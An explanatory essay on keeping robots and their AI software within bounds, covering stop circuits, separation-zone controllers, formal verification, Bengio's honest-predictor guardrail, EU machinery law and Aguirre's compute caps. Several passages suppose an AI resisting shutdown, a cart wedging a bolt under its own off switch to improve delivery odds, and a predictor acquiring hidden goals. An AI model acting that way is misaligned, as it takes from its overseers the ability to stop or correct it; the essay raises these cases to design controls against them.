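A robot's software can act only through the robot's hardware, so engineers can limit what the robot does without first working out the software's goals or understanding. The oldest of these limits are physical, and they work equally well whether the robot runs a language model or a script.

### Fences, weak motors and stop buttons

| Limit | How it works | What it guarantees | How it fails |
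|---|---|---|---|
| Short reach | Bolts fix the base to the floor, and the arm is only so long | The arm can't touch anything further away | The arm can still drop or throw things |
| Weak motors | The motors can't push harder than a set force | A steady push stays below that force | A fast arm can hit harder than its motors can push |
| Low top speed | Gears limit how fast each joint turns | Collisions carry little energy | A slow arm can still crush a hand against a wall |
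| Small battery | The robot stops when the charge runs out | No run outlasts the charge | A robot that takes itself to a charger can start again |
| Fence | Opening the gate cuts the power | Nobody can walk up to the moving robot | Someone may still be inside when the gate closes |
| Emergency stop | A button cuts power to the motors | The robot stops whatever its software is doing | Someone has to notice the problem and reach the button |

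A moving part's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed (½ × mass × speed²), so a 10-kilogram forearm that carries 20 joules at 2 metres per second carries only about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second.

The area of contact matters too. A push of 50 newtons through a padded surface of 50 square centimetres is mild, but the same push through a metal corner of half a square centimetre puts 100 times as much pressure on the skin. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2016 specification set limits on force, pressure and speed for robots working beside people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, includes part of that specification.

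In a hard-wired emergency stop, the button opens a circuit and releases a contactor, a heavy switch that a spring pulls open. This cuts power to the motors without relying on software. Engineers usually fit two contactors in series in case one sticks. If each sticks once in 10,000 presses, and the faults are independent, both will stick once in 100 million. But the same heat or dust could jam both. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a cautious rule that assumes a tenth of faults affect both parts at once. Under that rule, the pair fails about once in 100,000 presses, 1,000 times as often as if the faults were independent.

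Cutting the power stops most machines safely. A robot arm brakes and a cart rolls to a halt, but a walking humanoid falls over and may land on the person who pressed the stop button.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens set a small Unitree G1 humanoid to moving one-inch cubes in a partly enclosed cell. A light curtain, a row of light beams, covers the open side. When something breaks a beam, a safety-rated controller sends a wireless stop message, and software on the robot commands its balancing program to stand still. The robot should also stand still if the connection drops. Established methods can give a failure rate for everything up to when the message leaves the controller, but not for what happens next, because the robot's computer isn't safety-rated and no standard covers how to stop a balancing robot, which might be on one foot when the message arrives.

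A humanoid robot's stop button works only if the robot's own software is working. This is a good reason to choose wheels or a bolted base wherever the job allows.

### Stopping an arm before a person reaches it

A safety controller is a separate, simple device or program that stops or limits a robot regardless of its main software's commands. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one that uses a laser scanner to monitor two zones around a robot arm. The arm slows down when a person enters the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one.

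With illustrative numbers, for an arm that normally moves at 1 metre per second, it works like this:

1. The scanner repeatedly measures *d*, the distance in metres from the arm to the nearest person.
2. While *d* is above 2.2, the arm may move at full speed.
3. Between 2.2 and 1.2, the controller limits the arm to *d* − 1.2 metres per second. At 1.7 metres, for example, the arm may move at half speed.
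4. At 1.2, the arm stops. The controller keeps checking that it is still.
5. When the person walks away, the limit rises again. (Some systems, including the Siemens cell, stay stopped until a person resets them.)

The main software goes on sending its commands, but the arm never moves faster than the limit.

To choose these distances, engineers work out how far everything moves before the arm is still. Ding and colleagues use a standard formula for placing a light curtain:

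**S = K × T + C**

S is the distance needed between the curtain and the danger. K is a person's walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second. T is the time from detecting the person to the machine stopping, and C allows for a hand reaching past the sensor before the sensor detects it. If the arm may be moving towards the person, engineers have to add the distance the arm travels.

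Suppose the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. From full speed it needs 0.4 seconds to stop, so T is 0.5 seconds and the person walks 0.8 metres. The arm moves 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.2 metres while braking. Adding 0.9 metres for an outstretched hand and measurement errors gives a total of 2 metres.

| Arm's speed (metres per second) | T (seconds) | Person walks (metres) | Arm moves (metres) | Allowance (metres) | Distance needed (metres) |
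|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 3.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 1.26 |

The controller allows each speed only at a distance slightly greater than the minimum in the table. At half a metre per second, for example, the minimum is 1.48 metres and the controller uses 1.7 metres.

This guarantees that the arm will be still before anyone can touch it, as long as the assumptions hold. If someone fits a heavier gripper and braking takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.4, the arm needs 2.42 metres at full speed, so the outer zone is 22 centimetres too small. If a person were running at 3 metres per second, the arm would need 2.7 metres.

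Cautious assumptions also stop the arm when nobody is in danger. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, put this down partly to treating people as if they always moved at a constant speed. They use the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm would come during a worst-case stop. Their method relies on a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the situation is safe. In its usual form, the controller allows only movements that satisfy:

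**rate of change of h ≥ −α × h**

If *h* is the spare distance and α is 2 per second, *h* may shrink by at most 1 metre per second when half a metre is left, by 0.2 metres per second when a tenth of a metre is left, and not at all at zero. In experiments that included a real arm, the better of the two versions strayed 63 percent less from its planned path than the other. Fewer needless stops and detours should help safety as well as output, because an owner whose arm keeps stopping has a reason to shrink the zones.

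A controller that measures only distance can keep a robot arm at a safe speed, but it can't stop the arm from doing the wrong job. To prevent that, engineers have to limit the robot's main software.

### Erasing the memory after each job

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers on the weaknesses of AI systems that act in the physical world, mainly weaknesses that attackers can exploit. It arranges the systems' abilities in layers. A face-recognition lock only perceives. A museum guide robot also reasons and talks, a driverless car also plans, and a humanoid also handles objects. Future robots may add long-term memory and the use of other software. Each layer brings new weaknesses, and errors in the inner layers spread to the outer ones. Leaving out a layer removes its weaknesses, but also the abilities it provides.

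Long-term memory is often the easiest capability to leave out. The robot starts every job from the same stored copy of its software and erases its records at the end, so it can't carry a plan from one job to the next. The cart that learned to avoid aisle 6 couldn't have done so without records of many trips. Li and colleagues also warn that corrupted memories can make a robot repeat unsafe behaviour and that stored records can leak private data. Erasing the records limits both problems to a single job.

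This guarantee is weak if the job is long. A robot on an endless patrol would never forget, so its makers would need to erase its memory on a timer. Forgetting also means that a robot vacuum cleaner would have to map the house again every day. Its makers could let it keep the map but no record of who switched it off. They could also improve the software centrally and send out tested versions, as in Drexler's services model.

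Cutting a robot's network connection stops it from receiving remote instructions or sending anything out. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements because so many robots are now networked. But a disconnected robot can't call for help, and somebody has to install each update by hand. At 15 minutes per robot, updating 10,000 robots would take 2,500 hours. A compromise is to allow only a few messages, such as "stuck" going out and "stop" coming in.

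A small model trained for one task has less capacity for abilities the job doesn't need, but it may do the job worse, as the Toyota team's single-task networks did in unfamiliar conditions.

Engineers can avoid this trade-off by keeping the broad model and restricting its commands. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies this in software agents built for one business, such as an airline's booking assistant. The assistant can look up and refund tickets, but it can't browse the internet or run programs of its own. Ordinary code also checks each command before carrying it out. For example, it can block an attempt to cancel a flight the passenger has already taken.

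A model may break a rule that appears only in its prompt. On one set of tests, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52 to 20 percent. A correct check in the code prevents any violation. Across three sets of tests, code could enforce 74 percent of the rules, and 95 percent of those needed only simple checks. Agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, perhaps because a blocked command prompted the model to try something else.

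These were software agents, and many rules for robots are harder to write as code. A program can easily check "never open the gripper above one metre", but enforcing "never put detergent in food" requires a system that can recognise food.

### A failure rate and a reason to believe it

The guarantee that Aguirre calls for in Keep the Future Human needs a reason to believe the number it states.

Testing alone is rarely enough to show that a failure rate is very low. To show that a stop system fails less than once in 10 million hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, which is 3,400 systems running nonstop for a year.

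Safety engineers instead add up the known failure rates of the parts. In a Siemens example that Ding and colleagues cite, the parts that detect a press of the emergency stop have about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the controller has 5. Together, they fail dangerously about once in 19,000 years. If 10,000 of these systems ran day and night, one would fail dangerously about every two years, not counting failures of the contactors.

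These rates describe broken parts. They don't cover a mistake in the controller's program, which every copy would share. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, can rule out many such mistakes. Here is a simplified program for the arm:

```
Repeat:
1. Read d from the scanner.
2. If the reading is missing or d is below 1.2, set the speed limit to 0.
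3. Otherwise, set it to 1 or d − 1.2, whichever is lower.
```

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the limit is 0 whenever the scanner reports a person closer than 1.2 metres. If *d* is below 1.2, line 2 sets the limit to 0 and line 3 doesn't run, so the limit stays at 0. This argument covers every possible reading below 1.2 metres. If the scanner could report only 65,536 different distances, a computer could also test each one.

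Proofs about real programs are much longer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines that took experts years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows that AI can now do much of this work. Programmers often test software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into statements about every possible input, and the language model Claude proved them.

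EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks. They show that the test programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. A separate program checked each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

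These proofs cover programs for RISC-V chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86 chips, which are more widely used but harder to describe mathematically. Both projects examined the compiled program, which is what runs on the chip, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

These methods should easily handle a simple safety controller. But Anthropic's proofs don't cover how quickly a program responds, so the makers of the arm's controller would also have to prove that it reacts within the required 0.1 seconds.

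### Why a controller is easier to prove than a neural network

The network that interprets scenes in Figure AI's first Helix model has 7 billion adjustable numbers. None of them corresponds to a rule like line 2 above, so a proof can't go through the network's logic case by case.

Saying what the proof should show is even harder. "*d* is below 1.2" is a condition on one number, but for a camera, "a person is near the arm" is a condition on perhaps a million pixels. Nobody can write down exactly which pictures contain a person, which is why engineers train a network to recognise people. They could prove that the network's code never crashes, but the network could still mistake a hand for a towel.

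Engineers can verify the controller that limits a robot's neural network without proving anything about the network itself. Aguirre expects AI to help prove properties of more complex programs, including such controllers, and perhaps eventually of AI itself.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, point out that a proof shows only that a statement follows from a description of the program. Even if the proof is correct, the statement or the description may be wrong. In one of their examples, an AI had to translate the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It quietly added that *x* was a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so the condition could never be met and the false claim became provable. In another test, AI descriptions of real systems had nearly perfect syntax but scored only about 46 percent for matching the actual code.

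A proof about the arm would assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose someone runs at the arm once every 10,000 hours, and one run in a hundred ends in a collision. Collisions would then be about 170 times as frequent as the electronic failures in the Siemens example. The number in Aguirre's guarantee would depend almost entirely on how people behave around the arm, which its makers can learn only by watching them.

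### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Safety controllers and proofs don't change the main software's aims. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to train AI without aims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a question, such as whether a cart will hit someone if it enters aisle 4, and returns a probability.

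This resembles Karnofsky's original tool, but Bengio and colleagues worry that ordinary training could give even a predictor hidden goals. The first of their two main precautions is to label the training data so that most text counts only as evidence that somebody said it. The predictor then treats a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as something to explain, and is less likely to copy the robot's wishes.

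The second precaution is never to reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Training compares its answers only with the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Yudkowsky's medical planner went wrong because its score depended on what happened to the patient, and this predictor would have no such score. It also keeps no memory between questions.

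Ordinary code, which they call a scaffold, surrounds the predictor and decides what to do with its answers. It also uses the predictor as a guardrail. If *p* is the predicted chance of a specified harm when the system acts, and *p*₀ is the chance when it holds back, the scaffold blocks the action when:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α**

Suppose a moving cart has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone on a trip, and a parked cart has a 1 in a million chance of causing a collision by being in someone's way. The left side is then about 2.3, so the cart can make the trip only if its designers set α above 2.3. Moving is nearly always riskier than standing still, so a very strict guardrail would keep the cart parked.

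Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

**chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R**

To find R, they group possible predictors by how well they do in training. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is how much training could increase that share. They expect R to be tiny, because a predictor would have to understate the danger in many answers to carry out a harmful plan. If a flawed predictor did so half the time by chance, and the plan needed 30 such answers, R would be about 1 in a billion. If training made these predictors 1,000 times as common, the chance would still be only 1 in a million. (These numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't measure either quantity for a real system.)

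The argument has four main assumptions:

1. Dangerous predictors are rare among those that do equally well in training.
2. Training doesn't make them much more common.
3. Nothing in training depends on what the predictor's answers cause.
4. Nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to steer the result.

Even when the third assumption holds, it protects only partially. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right along a line, and the predictions influence which way it goes. A predictor that meets the symmetry condition can't always steer the number towards 5, because it has to treat 5 and −5 alike. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

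Bengio and colleagues also explain what the data labelling must achieve, but they don't give a finished method. Their argument is most useful for harms that require many coordinated wrong answers. A cart can hit someone after one unintentional mistake, and they say such mistakes are outside the paper's scope.

### What it would take to drive a robot

The paper also doesn't address the safety of agents built around the predictor, though it notes that a whole system may be an agent even if the predictor inside it isn't. A robot has to act, so the unanswered questions are about the scaffold around the predictor.

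In a cart that used such a predictor, software might turn the sensor readings into statements, and a separate network might propose several movements. The scaffold would query the predictor about whether each movement would deliver the bolts and whether it would hurt anyone. It would then reject the dangerous movements and choose from the rest. A safety controller would still limit the cart's speed.

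The cart's aim would then be in the scaffold, where people could read it, but the designers would still have to write it well. An accurate predictor would give a higher chance of delivery if the cart wedged a bolt under its off switch. If that action was among the proposals, a scaffold that chose whatever made delivery most likely would pick it. The designers would have to keep it off the list of proposals or count it as a harm.

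Speed is another obstacle. The Toyota robot makes a new plan every 0.8 seconds. If the scaffold checked 20 movements for 10 harms each, the predictor would have to make 200 predictions in that time, or one every 4 milliseconds. Bengio and colleagues also describe a slower mode, in which the predictor averages over several possible explanations. This mode might be fast enough for choosing a route but probably not for adjusting a grip.

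Small risks would also add up. A robot that made a plan every 0.8 seconds would make 108,000 a day. If each plan had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury, the robot would injure someone about every nine days, so the scaffold would need a risk limit for the whole job as well as for each movement.

The predictor would also depend on sensor data. If a camera missed a person and the software recorded the aisle as empty, even an honest predictor could rate driving down it as safe. Li and colleagues note that small changes in a camera's view can make a driverless car misread a stop sign, and they list the fragility of systems that combine several sensors among the field's overlooked problems. A safety controller with its own scanner could still stop the cart if the camera missed someone.

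Finally, the robot would need something safe to do whenever the guardrail blocked an action. A cart can usually stop, but a humanoid carrying hot soup down the stairs may be more likely to hurt someone if it stands still than if it keeps walking, so its designers would have to plan for both stopping and continuing to walk.

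## Can rules keep robots narrow?

Owners who could earn more by giving a robot a wider job have a reason to remove the limits its engineers built in. Laws can forbid this, or stop companies from selling such robots. European machinery law already ties each machine to the job its maker declares. Aguirre wants governments to go further and block AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, whatever job their makers declare.

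### A declared job and a risk assessment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a machine as linked parts, at least one of which moves, that somebody has joined "for a specific application". Before selling a machine, its maker has to:

1. Set the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that people's ordinary behaviour makes easy to predict.
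2. List the dangers it could create.
3. Estimate each risk from how likely an injury is and how bad it would be.
4. Decide which risks are too high.
5. Design those dangers out if possible, add guards against the rest, and warn users about whatever remains.

Workers will probably try to ride on a cart that carries bolts along marked aisles, so its maker has to plan for that, perhaps by giving the cart a sloping top. The maker probably doesn't have to plan for someone using it to deliver a bomb, since hardly anyone would.

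Makers of most machines can do the whole check themselves. The law treats a robot arm without a gripper or a program as partly completed machinery, because it can't yet do any particular job. Whoever installs the arm to sand cutting boards then has to assess the sanding.

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, divides the work in a similar way, with one part for the robot's maker and another for whoever builds the robot into a workplace. The standard is voluntary, but the EU presumes that a machine meets the law if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for that law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until the harmonised ones come out. For a factory arm, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the obvious place to start.

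### Machines that change themselves

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying degrees of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space", which is close to a legal definition of a tool-style robot. People must be able to correct the machine at any time, and it must keep records of its safety software's decisions for a year.

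Another rule forbids anything that interferes with stopping the moving parts of any machine, self-evolving or not. A cart that wedged a bolt under its own off switch would break this rule, whatever the cause.

The maker also needs an outside body to check any self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function, such as a network that spots people and stops the arm. A network that only chooses which towel to pick up doesn't perform a safety function. The maker can therefore avoid the outside check by using a simple, separate controller to keep people safe, which is usually the better design anyway.

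However, Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't technically define "self-evolving", and warns that the term may cover more than many engineers expect. But it might mean only machines that keep learning after they are sold. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives some support to this narrower reading, because its introduction describes machines that work on defined tasks but can learn new actions and become more autonomous. Under this reading, the task limit wouldn't apply to a humanoid whose maker had trained its network on hundreds of jobs and then frozen it.

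The limit is also only as narrow as the task the maker defines, which could be "helping around the house" rather than "folding towels." A maker who declares a broad task has more to assess, because jobs can be dangerous in combination, like handling detergent and then making soup. A robot with 10 jobs has 45 possible pairs, and one with 50 has 1,225. The extra assessment makes general robots expensive to certify, but the rules don't forbid them.

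In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI by risk. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the end of double checks and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE represents the industry, so that figure may be high. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the change came at short notice and had long been contentious.

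The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Commission has to carry that requirement over to machinery, and the wording it chooses will affect how much a factory robot may do without anyone watching.

### Standards for humanoids

Humanoids don't fit existing standards well, partly because no standard covers how to stop a robot that has to keep its balance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the main safety standards lagged behind the technology.

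In Europe, a factory humanoid falls under the Machinery Regulation, but a household one might not. The regulation excludes household appliances, such as washing machines, that the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment already cover. If a humanoid with Wi-Fi that cooks and carries laundry downstairs also counts as an appliance, the Machinery Regulation's task limit might not apply to it.

The United States has traditionally relied on voluntary standards and employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe, rather than on approving machines before they are sold.

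China has published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports their main figures. A humanoid should be able to walk at 1 metre per second or faster on flat ground, pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90 percent of the time and fragile or soft ones at least 85 percent, and move loads of 15 kilograms or more. It should slow to 0.5 metres per second near people.

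Apart from that last figure, these are minimum abilities. E Lei, who works on standards at the Beijing centre that led drafting of the part on movement, calls them a floor, not a ceiling. They are recommendations rather than legal requirements, according to RFID World's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026). A robot could meet all of them and still take on any number of jobs.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft plan for more standards, including grades for humanoids' abilities, a unique identifier for each robot and assessments of their effects on society. Identifiers would help inspectors trace a robot whose owner had changed its job. But the draft defines a humanoid partly by its ability to do complex tasks autonomously, and China is regulating these robots so that it can use more of them, with the goal of enough capacity to deploy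 humanoids on a scale of 10,000.

### Aguirre's caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre would regulate AI systems by what they can do, even if nobody has yet used them for anything dangerous. The plan starts with two hard limits on computing, because governments can measure computing more easily than intelligence. No model's training could use more than 10²⁷ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and no AI system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The second limit is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

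The training total would include the computing used to prepare the data. A company that trained a small model on a large model's answers would have to count the large model's training too. Otherwise it could build a forbidden model, copy its abilities into a smaller one and declare only the smaller one.

Governments could enforce the caps through the chips, which only a few companies can make. Each chip could carry a secret key and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. It could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

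Below the caps, Aguirre sorts systems into tiers. A safety case, in this table, is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Perhaps a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
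| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over either computing cap | Banned unless countries agree to raise the cap | Banned unless countries agree to raise the cap |

Regulators would need years to set this up, so Aguirre wants to change liability law first. Normally, an injured person has to show that a company was at fault. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm their systems cause whether or not the developers were at fault. Grossly negligent executives could also be personally liable.

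For example, suppose each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million injury, and victims can prove fault in a fifth of cases. Injuries then cost the company an average of $20 per robot per year under ordinary liability and $100 under strict liability. A safety device that prevents all of these injuries for $50 per robot per year would save the company money only under strict liability.

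Tools would get lighter treatment. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive (unable to do much without a person), limited in computing power, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies will then choose to build tools, and will not build AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

Strict liability works less well for very large harms. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Aguirre accepts that liability can't replace regulation for harms on that scale.

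### A welding arm, a taxi and a household humanoid

Aguirre's tiers don't apply to a welding arm that follows a script, because it hasn't learned anything and so isn't AI in Aguirre's sense. They would apply to an arm that had learned to find its own seams. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy covers systems that can do real tasks with many steps and little human oversight, and it includes robots as an example. Strong intelligence means matching a human expert at whatever the system does best. A learning arm that welded as well as an expert would therefore be strong in both autonomy and intelligence and belong in RT-2, even though it could only weld.

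A driverless taxi is autonomous but not general. Aguirre names autonomous vehicles as examples of both RT-1 and RT-2. The taxi belongs in RT-2 if it drives as well as an expert and in RT-1 if it doesn't. Because it is narrow, its maker would still face ordinary liability and follow existing road rules. The EU's Machinery Regulation doesn't cover it, since cars have their own approval law.

The household humanoid could fall into almost any tier. If it has only a motor network that needs separate training for each chore and often fails, it is strong only in autonomy and belongs in RT-1. Its maker might then add a language model to plan the chores. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of strong generality and OpenAI's later model o3 as an example of strong intelligence. A planner with both properties would put the robot in RT-3, even if the robot still dropped things.

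| Machine | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Aguirre's tier | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted welding arm | Not AI | Not AI | Not AI | None | Applies |
| Welding arm that finds its own seams | Strong | Weak | Strong if it matches an expert | RT-1 or RT-2 | Applies, perhaps with the task limit |
| Driverless taxi | Strong | Weak | Strong if it matches an expert | RT-1 or RT-2 | Doesn't apply |
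| Household humanoid, motor network only | Strong | Weak | Weak | RT-1 | Unclear |
| The same humanoid with a leading language model | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 | Unclear |

The last row fits the worry that a robot could reason its way out of its role, since the language model supplies most of that reasoning. But RT-3 requires approval before training, and the developer would usually have trained the model long before anyone put it in a robot. The definition of autonomy also includes what people can "easily" make a system do. Many current language models can carry out long programming jobs alone, so they would probably belong in RT-3 even if no one put them in a robot.

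The tiers depend heavily on how people judge words like "easily" and, in the phrase about human oversight, "significant". A taxi that gets a minute of human help an hour is clearly autonomous, and a robot whose owner approves every movement clearly isn't, but a humanoid that asks permission before each chore could be classed as either. If asking permission moved it from RT-3 to RT-2, its maker would have a reason to add an approval button that people press without checking what they're approving. Aguirre also admits that the three properties are hard to separate, because a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

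A law can still be useful when its terms are vague. Courts already decide what counts as careless driving, for example. But basing a ban on vague terms is risky, so Aguirre wants the one absolute ban to be based on a number.

### A tenth of the cap

Aguirre's cap may miss the systems it is meant to stop. If better training methods let a company build a model that was strong in all three properties with only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a tenth of the cap, the ban wouldn't apply to it.

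The company might escape strict liability too. Aguirre would let developers avoid it if their models used at most a tenth as much computing as the caps allow, which is 10²⁶ operations in training, so this model might qualify as small. (Aguirre's way of counting includes data preparation and any larger models that helped, so its official total might be higher.)

Lowering the cap would help only for a while. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁶ in about two and a half years and 10²⁵ in about five. Aguirre expects that the caps will need tightening and accepts that they could eventually stop being useful.

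The caps are even less suited to robots. Training a network takes roughly six operations per adjustable number for each piece of training data. A network with 7 billion adjustable numbers, like the larger one in Figure AI's first Helix, would need about 4 × 10²³ operations to learn from 10 trillion pieces of data. That is less than 1/2,000 of the training cap. A robot carrying one H100 chip would run at about 1/100,000 of the speed limit.

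OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree not to go past a given score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient training method wouldn't get round a limit on loss, because the limit depends on how well a model predicts text, not on how much computing its training used. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the scores of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan is interested in shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A score for predicting text also wouldn't apply to a motor network that had learned only from recordings of movement.

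### Updates after the sale

A software download can also take a robot outside its tier or its declared job. European law deals with this under its rules on "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change that the maker didn't plan and that creates a new danger or increases an existing one. The danger must also be serious enough to require new guards that affect the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's legal duties and must assess the machine again.

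Suppose another company sells software that lets a towel-folding humanoid fry food. This would probably count under the rule, because hot oil is a new danger and the robot might need a new sensor connected to its safety controller. If the software instead let the robot go through the owner's papers and report what it found, it probably wouldn't count, because the robot wouldn't need a new safety guard. The rule covers changes in physical danger, so a robot's role can expand a lot without a new assessment.

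Updates the maker planned don't count either, though the maker should have included them in the original risk assessment. A maker could deal with this by declaring a broad use from the start.

Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring an assessment whenever an update adds a job. If each assessment cost €20,000, a maker that added 50 jobs would pay €1 million. That is €100 per robot for a maker with 10,000 robots in use, but €10,000 per robot for one with 100. The rule would favour large companies and give small ones a reason to keep their robots narrow.

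Inspectors could at least find the changes. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to run safely and to keep evidence of any changes to that software. An owner who wanted to hide a robot's new job would have to tamper with that record as well.

### Downloaded models and rival countries

Some companies publish their models for anyone to download and modify, as Perceptron did with a model that controls robots. Keep the Future Human warns that users can usually strip the safeguards out of such models and calls for strict limits on what developers may release. Aguirre also wants regulators who assess a published model to assume that someone will remove any safeguard that can be removed.

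Robots are a little easier to keep narrow than chatbots, because a download can't change a robot's body. Although new software can enable a humanoid to pick locks, it can't extend the reach of a bolted arm. For a robot whose owner might load any software, regulators should rely most on weak motors, low speeds and controllers that updates can't change.

Competition between countries is a bigger problem for the caps than for machinery law. A company that can't train a large model in one country can train it in another and sell access everywhere. Aguirre therefore wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate a treaty with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes would monitor computing, and countries that didn't join would have trouble buying the chips.

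A robot works in a particular place, so a country can ban it from its own factories without anyone else's agreement. But the factories might move to a country that allows it. A treaty on advanced chips would do little to prevent this, since a humanoid needs few such chips. Xinhua reports that China has developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total.

Governments were still far from adopting Aguirre's plan in late 2026. The EU had a task limit for some machines but no limit on how general a robot could be, and China's new standards had neither. The United States had moved further from the plan by rescinding a 2023 executive order that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

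The Machinery Regulation does not cover machines designed specially for armies or police forces. It therefore sets no task limit on such robots, including those that a dictator could order to fire on a crowd.

### Would it be enough to regulate uses?

Critics can argue that strict limits would sacrifice too many benefits. A general household robot could help an old person stay at home, and a rule that kept it in RT-3 might delay it for years. Aguirre accepts that some benefits, such as new cures, would come later without AGI. The argument for waiting is that people can still have the benefits afterwards, but they can't undo a catastrophe. This argument is strong if the risk is large and the wait is short, but it weakens as the wait gets longer, because people who die or need care in the meantime lose those benefits for good.

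The alternative is to regulate what people do with robots rather than the models that run them. This works for most of the dangers of ordinary robots. A regulator doesn't need to know how intelligent a kitchen robot is to limit its speed near a child, and the same limit works for next year's robot. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which regulators can require for each use.

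Regulating robots by their declared use works less well when the danger doesn't depend on that use. A language model that resists shutdown may do so whether its robot is folding towels or stacking shelves, and a towel-folding test might not reveal it. If the same model runs 100,000 humanoids in homes, shops and warehouses, separate regulators could each approve their own share while nobody assessed the whole fleet, so somebody would have to test the model itself.

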